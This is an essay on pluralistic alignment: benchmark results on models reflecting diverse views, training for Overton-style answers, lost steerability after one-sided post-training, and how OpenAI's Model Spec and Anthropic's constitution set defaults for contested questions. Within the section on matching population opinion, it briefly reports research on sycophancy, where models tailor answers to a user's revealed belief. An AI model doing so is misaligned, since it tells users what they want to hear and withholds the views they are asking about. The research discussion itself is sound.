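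| Main model | Alone | Told to reflect diverse views | Modular Pluralism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 |

A simple instruction worked better than the community models every time, and seven of the eight models did better alone than with community models added. Among versions without post-training, the instruction worked better in six of eight cases. Human judges and GPT-4 also preferred the instructed answers. On steerability, the main models did best alone or with an instruction. Modular Pluralism did relatively better at matching distributions and scored highest in some of those tests.

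Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' comments left out many relevant points. Models trained on political news may have little to add about organ donation, so the result counts more against these six models than against the idea of consulting communities. Even so, any elaborate method should have to beat a one-sentence instruction. In work on the Community Alignment dataset, researchers also got much more varied answers just by asking for them.

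Covering values is an odd goal for some of these questions. One situation in the test is "donating a kidney when i have only one". A useful answer would start with the medical fact that nobody can live without a kidney unless they get dialysis or a transplant. A model could mention autonomy, generosity and religious belief but miss that fact. By Sorensen and colleagues' definitions, that part of the question has a correct answer and doesn't need a range of views.

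### Training a model to give the range of views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a single small model to give Overton answers without being instructed to and without outside help. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

Their data came from a collection of 31,000 social situations with 218,000 perspectives on them in total. They removed near-duplicates and made sure that each situation had at least five distinct perspectives. The model first learned to list perspectives in a fixed format and then summarise them for the user. Its reward had three parts:

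*R* = *α*₁ × coverage + *α*₂ × uniqueness + format

*Coverage* is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and *uniqueness* is the share of the answer's perspectives that are distinct. The constants *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much each counts. Suppose the reference list for the job question has five perspectives and the model gives four, two of which are nearly the same. If its three distinct perspectives all match the list, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4. The software that compares perspectives lets each reference match only once, because the model could otherwise earn credit repeatedly for rewording one popular view.

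This time, training raised coverage far more than an instruction did. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 averaged 16.6 out of 100 for coverage when asked normally, 27.2 when told to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. The trained model also beat an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and outperformed a modular system by 19.1%.

However, the main test drew on the same collection as the training, and a model wrote the perspectives in that collection before people reviewed them. The trained model may therefore have learned another model's description of what people disagree about. Fu and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' questions. This is better evidence because real people supplied the views on those questions, though all of them lived in the United States.

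### Losing the ability to take the other side

Communities that adapt a model through its prompt need it to be steerable. Leibo and colleagues observed in 2024 that a short instruction could often make a model take on a very different character. New experiments suggest that developers can remove this ability through training.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement. The questions described everyday decisions with two possible actions, one for each end of a scale such as collectivism to individualism. The researchers used six scales and trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of every scale. They excluded all questions about work and family from the training to test whether the effects would spread to new topics.

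As intended, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt named no perspective. But they also got steadily worse at taking the opposite side when told to, including on questions about work and family. Where an instruction failed, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. They kept the ability to argue for the opposite side in their own words for longer, but this also declined with more training.

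The models might have been refusing to take the other side, or they might have lost the ability to recognise it. To find out which, the researchers described one side and asked the models which of two answers expressed it. The models' ability to recognise the right answer fell at about the same rate as their ability to give it, so refusal explained only a small share of the failures. When the researchers trained the Llama models on recognition questions alone, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

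Commercial post-training mixes many goals and is rarely this one-sided, so the loss in commercial models may not be the same size. But the same kind of loss could still occur in the job case. If a developer trained its model hard enough to treat careers as each adult's own choice, the young woman might get a poor imitation of her grandmother's view when she asked about the move.

Other training methods seem to do less damage. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes a form of post-training meant to preserve the range of answers a model gives. In most comparisons it left models as steerable as they were before post-training, and sometimes more so. Ordinary instruction training made the probabilities that Gemma and Qwen models assigned to their answers less accurate in all ten comparisons.

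More steerability isn't always better. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reports how far prompts favouring government power or individual rights shifted models' support for restricting rights. Gemma 3 27B's support shifted a lot in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted the prompts more in some languages than in others. A developer may well want its model to resist such prompts, but it's hard to defend resistance that depends on the language a community speaks.

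### A population split 70 to 30

Researchers often test distributional pluralism with the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Suppose 70% of a population would tell the young woman to go and 30% would tell her to stay, so *P* = (0.7, 0.3). The model says "go" 95% of the time, so *Q* = (0.95, 0.05). The calculation compares each distribution with their midpoint, *R* = (0.825, 0.175), using natural logarithms:

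- From *P* to *R*: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.825) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.175) ≈ 0.047
- From *Q* to *R*: 0.95 ln(0.95/0.825) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.175) ≈ 0.071
- Average of the two: 0.059
- Distance, the square root of the average: 0.24

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state which logarithm they used and whether they took the square root, because these choices change a model's score. With natural logarithms, a model that tossed a fair coin would be only 0.14 from this population, so by this measure it would represent people better than the model that almost always sides with the majority.

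Preference training can easily produce such a gap. In the standard theory, if every answer on one side earns at least Δ more reward than every answer on the other, training multiplies the odds of the favoured side by at least *e*^(*β*Δ). The parameter *β* is larger when training does less to keep the model close to its starting point. Moving the odds from 70:30 to 95:5 means multiplying them by about 8, and a *β*Δ of about 2.1 is enough to do that.

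Dierking and colleagues propose giving the developer a target *q* for how often each view should appear, and penalising the model for straying from it. In their analysis, the share for each view that best balances reward against this penalty is proportional to *p*^(1−*α*) × *q*^*α*, where *p* is the share the view would get from reward training alone and *α* is the strength of the penalty, from 0 to 1. If reward training alone would split two views 95 to 5 and the target is 70 to 30, a penalty strength of one half gives a split of about 87 to 13. They have tried a practical version in only two settings, where it moved the models closer to their targets. The developer still has to choose *q*, which includes choosing the population whose views it should reflect.

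Even a model that matches perfectly (distance 0) can be a poor guide for one person. It would have a 30% chance of telling the young woman to stay, whether her father is seriously ill or her parents are rich and healthy. If she asked twice in separate conversations, she would get contradictory advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). She would learn more from one answer that explained how opinion divides and what it depends on.

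A model could also match the population by agreeing with every user. If 70 of 100 users already want to go and 30 want to stay, its answers will split 70 to 30. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) raises this objection to judging pluralism across a whole population, since each conversation may still be one-sided. There is evidence that this happens with Overton answers too. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer of the claims people make in real discussions once the user had revealed a belief. The young woman might therefore hear less about her parents' side if she mentions that she has already packed.

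### Whether one system should represent everyone

In their 2024 theory, Leibo and colleagues object that most of this research looks for technical ways to make a single AI represent diverse views better, usually by combining many people's preferences into one choice. They think social stability depends more on whether people accept the way a choice is made. Jurors, for example, are supposed to apply the law and set their own preferences aside, and the losing side can accept the verdict because the procedure was proper. A system that averages opinions gives the losing side no comparable reason to accept its choice. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many AI systems under many authorities, and they expect the problem of representing everyone to become much less pressing if people can pick a system that suits them.

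The objection is strong as it applies to authority. A company would decide which Keralites to ask and which of their views were reasonable, and the association in Toronto would have no standing to contest the result.

It is weaker as a prediction of what people will use. Sorensen and colleagues point out that the field has moved towards general systems that serve many kinds of people for many purposes. A young woman with a question at midnight will probably type it into whatever app is already on her phone. The twelve families too few to maintain their own version will probably do the same. Since a few general models will answer such questions anyway, it is better if their responses reflect that more than one answer is reasonable.

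Separate versions may also isolate groups from one another. Leibo and colleagues raise this concern about companion chatbots. They describe a man who allegedly turned violent after swapping racist memes with a friend for six months, which had begun as a joke, and they note that a chatbot that mirrored his humour could have taken the friend's place. They suggest that companion chatbots should reflect the norms of the wider society as well as those of their user.

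Overton answers would not necessarily bring groups together. Leibo and colleagues cite experiments in which showing social media users opposing views either had no effect on polarization or increased it. A chatbot may have a different effect from a feed because its answers don't tell users what their friends think. Until someone tests whether Overton answers reduce conflict between groups, that benefit is speculative, and the case for them is that they inform the person who asks.

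The two approaches also depend on each other. A community that adapts a general model by writing rules in its prompt can succeed only if the model can still take that community's side, an ability that Dierking and colleagues saw disappear. A general model, in turn, needs somebody to tell it what each community's views are. A developer could let the Keralite association correct the list of views that the model attributes to Keralites, and let members who disagree with the association add their own. That would answer part of Leibo and colleagues' objection, although the developer would still choose which associations to listen to.

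## Setting the default for users whose community is unknown

Whatever a general model does with the young woman's one-line message is its default. Refusing to answer is also a choice, because it leaves her alone with whatever pressure her family applies. Asking her a question is a default too, since somebody decided that the model should ask and what it should ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the model's "best guess" when neither the user nor the operator has stated a preference.

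Even if one in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users told it which norms to follow, its default guess would still apply to more than a billion others.

### Six candidates

| Default | What the young woman might hear |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's own values | That it is her decision, if the company's staff believe adults choose their own careers |
| The strictest norm among likely users | That she should not go without her parents' consent |
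| The most common norm | Whatever the largest group of users believes |
| Neutrality between views | That people disagree, with the reasons on each side and no recommendation |
| Principles most people could accept | That she should not deceive her parents or abandon anyone who needs her, and that nobody may force her to stay |
| Asking the user | "Would your parents struggle without you?" |

A developer that openly follows its own values is at least easy to hold responsible. But its staff are a small and unusual group, and the young woman had no part in choosing them.

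Defaulting to the strictest norm works better for swearing or nudity, where communities mostly differ in how much they allow, than for family conflicts, where there may be no single strictest norm. One community is strict about daughters obeying, another is strict about outsiders commenting on family quarrels, and a third would be appalled to see a machine send a grown woman to ask her father's permission. An AI system could satisfy all three only by staying silent.

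The most common norm depends on who uses the product. Suppose that of 100 users, 45 would leave the decision to the daughter, 35 would leave it to her parents, and 20 think it depends on the family's circumstances. The default favours the daughter, although 55 users disagree with it. If the company then gains 40 users who all side with the parents, 75 of 140 users hold that view and the default reverses, even though nobody has changed their mind.

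Widely acceptable principles rule out some bad answers, such as telling her to vanish overnight, but they don't determine what she should do if her parents are healthy and financially secure and simply disapprove. The developer needs another default for that case. Asking her helps if she replies and if a wrong guess would do more harm than the interruption. Developers' published rules combine several of these approaches.

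### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The October 29, 2026 version is the eighth since May 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese comparison of the new text with the previous one. OpenAI organized the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

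The *chain of command* settles which instructions the model follows when they conflict. Each rule has one of five levels of authority:

- **Root:** nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
- **System:** OpenAI sets the rule, for instance according to the product or the user's age, and operators and users can't change it.
- **Developer:** the operator can change the rule ("developer" is OpenAI's word for an operator).
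- **User:** the user can change the rule, but only by an explicit instruction.
- **Guideline:** the context alone can be enough to set the rule aside.

OpenAI wants to put as many rules as possible at the lowest level of its hierarchy, to give users the most freedom and avoid paternalism. In the commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found this hierarchy fundamentally the same as before the update.

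The default for contested questions is harder to override than the default for style. OpenAI explained in March that objectivity sits at the user level because such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the October version of the Model Spec keeps this approach. A user or operator can tell the model to take a particular side, but the model should not take one because it suspects the user would like to hear it.

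A new subsection of OpenAI's Model Spec, "Consider context carefully", covers what the model may do with memories, files and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German guide for companies, lists its main rules. The model should not use a fact "merely because it is available", and it should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. An inferred preference never overrides an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask.

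One of OpenAI's examples shows how much weight a model should give a user's old statement. A user once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and now wants to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, because placing the order straight away would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight.

Under these rules, if the young woman mentions that her family is from Kerala and that their opinion matters to her, the model can discuss how relatives might react, but it should not infer that she wants to hear her parents' side defended. The shift that Jeripity Venkata measured after "I am from India" could therefore be partly what OpenAI intends and partly what it forbids. The model may take likely family obligations into account, which is a crude use of context, but it breaks the rule on objectivity if it assumes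 that an Indian user must want collectivist conclusions.

The October version also adds a default on social norms. The model should consider everyone its work affects, including people who appear in a task and people who will rely on the result, and follow the relevant social and professional norms. If those norms allow several reasonable approaches, it should briefly explain the important trade-offs when the user would probably want to compare them. This default suits the manager writing to a supplier abroad, because the letter has a recipient and is of a recognisable kind. It is less useful for the job question, where people disagree about which norms are relevant.

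Human agency probably matters more for that question. OpenAI wants the model to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It warns that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. So the assistant should tell the young woman about her options and their consequences without lecturing her, and it should not take her parents' place as the one she obeys.

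This default still favours the daughter, since her parents have no place in the chain of command. A defender could reply that leaving the decision to her lets her follow either community's norms, since she can still do what her parents ask. A default that left the decision to her parents would not give her that choice. This is a good reason to prefer leaving it to her, but it won't persuade families who think the decision isn't hers alone to make.

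Mowshowitz objects that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The job question is a hard case because agency, care for others and objectivity support somewhat different answers. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so she might get an answer that OpenAI would consider wrong.

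### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies less on rules than OpenAI's Model Spec does, and Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action.

Anthropic's passage on pluralism says that Claude should be something that people of many traditions, religions and worldviews would have reason to welcome. Anthropic adds that this does not require being bland or pleasing everyone. Claude should help people on their own terms, take objections seriously and be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Where ethical traditions disagree, it should give special weight to cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This guidance comes closest to the default of using principles that most people could accept.

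Anthropic compares Claude's role on divisive political and moral subjects to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude gives balanced information in neutral terms and doesn't volunteer an opinion. This reticence applies to disagreements about values or uncertain evidence, but where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should similarly give several points of view on contested subjects unless the user asks for a particular one.

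Operators can change many of Claude's defaults and widen or narrow what their users may change, within limits that Anthropic sets. A Catholic advice line could have Claude advise the young woman according to church teaching, but not withhold basic safety information if her life were at risk or hide from her that there are things Claude won't help with.

Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude, which usually can't verify who is writing, imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and look for the response that works best across all of them. Anthropic offers this mainly for requests that might be harmful, but it also fits the job question well. Suppose 1,000 women send the young woman's question. Most have parents who will complain but then help them pack. Some have a father who needs nursing, and a few have a father who would lock them in. A reply that asks who depends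 on her, and adds a line on where to get help if anyone threatens her, takes the first group a few extra seconds and could matter enormously to the last.

The exercise works well for unknown facts but less well for disputed values. To choose the best response, Claude needs some view of whether a daughter who leaves with her parents unreconciled has done well or badly. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect a user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. But the communities disagree about whether a daughter's career is within her own purview, so this default probably leans the same way as OpenAI's.

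### Bland answers

Leibo and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't know its setting has to produce answers suited to the strictest setting it might be in. A joke that works in a comedy club can be cruel at a funeral, so a model that can't tell which setting it is in will avoid the joke.

The options narrow quickly if every community must accept the answer. Suppose each community would accept 95 of every 100 possible answers, and that communities' objections are unrelated. Ten communities would all accept about 60 of the answers (100 × 0.95¹⁰), and fifty would all accept only about 8. Real objections overlap, so the number shrinks more slowly, but it can't grow as a product reaches more communities. The remaining answers are likely to have little content. For example, "Only you can decide what's right for you and your family" offends almost nobody but gives the young woman nothing to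 act on.

The argument is stronger against a default that tries to satisfy everyone than against defaults in general. A developer can accept that some people will dislike an answer, as Anthropic says it does. The argument should also apply less to defaults that change easily with context. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules so that style could follow users' preferences, which should help with tone, but someone who gives no context will still get the general-purpose answer.

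### Cultural lean and sameness

An answer can be bland in tone and still favour one culture. The studies described earlier suggest that models' defaults lean towards individualist, secular and self-expressive values, although the direction varies somewhat with the test and the language of the question.

People who write with AI may absorb some of its Western lean. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write short texts on topics such as a favourite food or festival, some with AI suggestions as they typed and some without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards American styles, both in what they mentioned and in how they described it. For food and festivals, the model tended to suggest pizza and Christmas. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions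 and Americans 19%, but Indians had to correct them more often and so saved less effort per suggestion.

The experiment was small, covered two countries and used one model. It also tested suggestions that appear mid-sentence, which are harder to ignore than advice a person has asked for. It doesn't show that people's tastes changed, since someone may leave "Christmas" in a practice text and still celebrate Diwali.

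Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell found separate evidence that AI suggestions can change users' opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, they had people write about disputed subjects such as the death penalty with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The participants' attitudes moved towards that side, and warning them about the bias did not prevent the shift. The researchers had biased the assistant on purpose, so the size of the shift is little guide to the effect of ordinary assistants. But the result is a reason to worry about unintended bias that few users notice.

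Switching to another company's model may not help much. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across a larger set of open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The metaphor test didn't measure moral judgment, but if models agree this closely about family duties too, the young woman could get the same default from three assistants and believe she had heard three independent opinions.

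### What a published default is good for

Publishing a default lets people compare a model's behaviour with what the company intended. OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and it has released test scenarios to check its models against its Model Spec. If ChatGPT told every daughter to obey her father, a critic could point to the Spec's passage on agency and ask why the model didn't follow it.

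A shared default is also predictable, so the operator of a careers service can plan around it and write instructions only where it wants something different. Someone is also responsible for choosing a shared default. When a model changes its advice because a question is in Korean, users can't easily find anyone who decided that it should.

These benefits depend on how specific the text is. Two people could read "relevant social norms" and expect opposite answers to the job question, and neither answer would breach the rule. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that developers around the world now publish such documents but have little independent guidance on writing them. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that Microsoft published its own in September 2026.

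People may also be able to inspect a rule but have no power to change it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) conceded that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts". Its remedy was to let users and operators override them. That helps people who know what to ask for, but a user who has never heard an assistant take her grandmother's side may not realise that it can.

### Whether neutrality is possible

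A model that doesn't take sides still has to select which views to include. Even a careful list of reasonable views, the Overton answer of the previous section, leaves some out, puts one first, and describes them in words that can favor a side. For example, "against her parents' wishes" and "without her parents' blessing" can describe the same move, but the first sounds more like defiance. Treating a question as open is also taking a position, because some people think the answer is obvious.

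In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) accept this objection but argue that neutrality is still a useful goal. They propose eight ways to approximate it, some for single answers and others for whole systems or the range of available models. A standard can be useful even if nothing fully meets it. For example, no courtroom is perfectly impartial, but people can still tell a fair trial from one in which the judge is related to the plaintiff.

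Researchers have measured even-handedness in at least two ways, one of which is to ask users. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, had 10,007 Americans judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant.

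Another way to test even-handedness is to send a model matching requests from opposite sides. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, such as requests for an argument for and against the same policy. A model passed a pair if it gave both sides equally deep, willing and well-supported help. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 97% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the main judge, so the small gaps near the top mean little, but Llama 4's much lower score is harder to dismiss. All of these models have since been replaced.

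Both tests concern American politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans identically and still assume, as most of both parties might, that a 24-year-old's career is her own decision. A test for the job question would ask the model, in separate conversations, to write a letter making the daughter's case for going and a letter making the parents' case for her staying. People from both kinds of family would then judge whether the letters were equally persuasive and contained the same number of caveats. The result would show whether the model had put the same effort into both letters, though not which letter was right.

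### Who should choose

At OpenAI, staff choose the default. Any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of it, and representatives of several departments approve the final text. OpenAI says it wants models to follow instructions, within limits, partly because it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But for users who give no instructions, somebody at the company still has to make a moral decision about what the model will treat as an open question.

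OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people outside the company reviewed model behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to value-laden requests and gave their reasons. OpenAI then used a model to rank the answers according to the Spec and looked for places where the two sets of rankings differed.

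The participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they did not. It turned down two others for the time being. Participants were more willing than the company to let models write political messages tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI cited the danger of large-scale political targeting. They were also more willing to let models write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said it agreed with in principle but needed more work to do properly.

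Both refusals may well have been sensible, but they show that OpenAI had the final say. It picked the requests, recruited the participants, built the model that interpreted the Spec and decided which disagreements to act on. General agreement in such a survey is also weak evidence of agreement on the hardest questions. People in Oslo and Kochi could approve of nearly every answer and still want opposite advice for the young woman.

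A sample of 1,000 people can't represent many communities separately. If it were proportional to world population, it would include four people from Kerala, which has about 35 million, and probably one or none from Norway. Sampling the same number of people from every country would help Norway but not Kerala, which isn't a country. A vote of all users would give the most weight to the places where the product sells best.

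Huang and colleagues described a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones to decide how models behave. A government could instead set the default for its territory, but the Thai and Chinese cases show how it might misuse that power. Leaving the choice to competition works only if companies offer different defaults and users can tell them apart, which is doubtful given the evidence that models are similar.

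It would be more promising to let the public decide a few defaults than to have it advise on all of them. OpenAI could choose one narrow question, such as whether a model should mention parents' interests when an adult asks about a career and says nothing about her family. It could put the question to panels in several regions, with enough daughters and parents in each to see where the two groups differ, and promise to adopt any answer that most people in every region accept. If no answer met that standard, the company would have to choose one itself and publish the disagreement along with its reasons.
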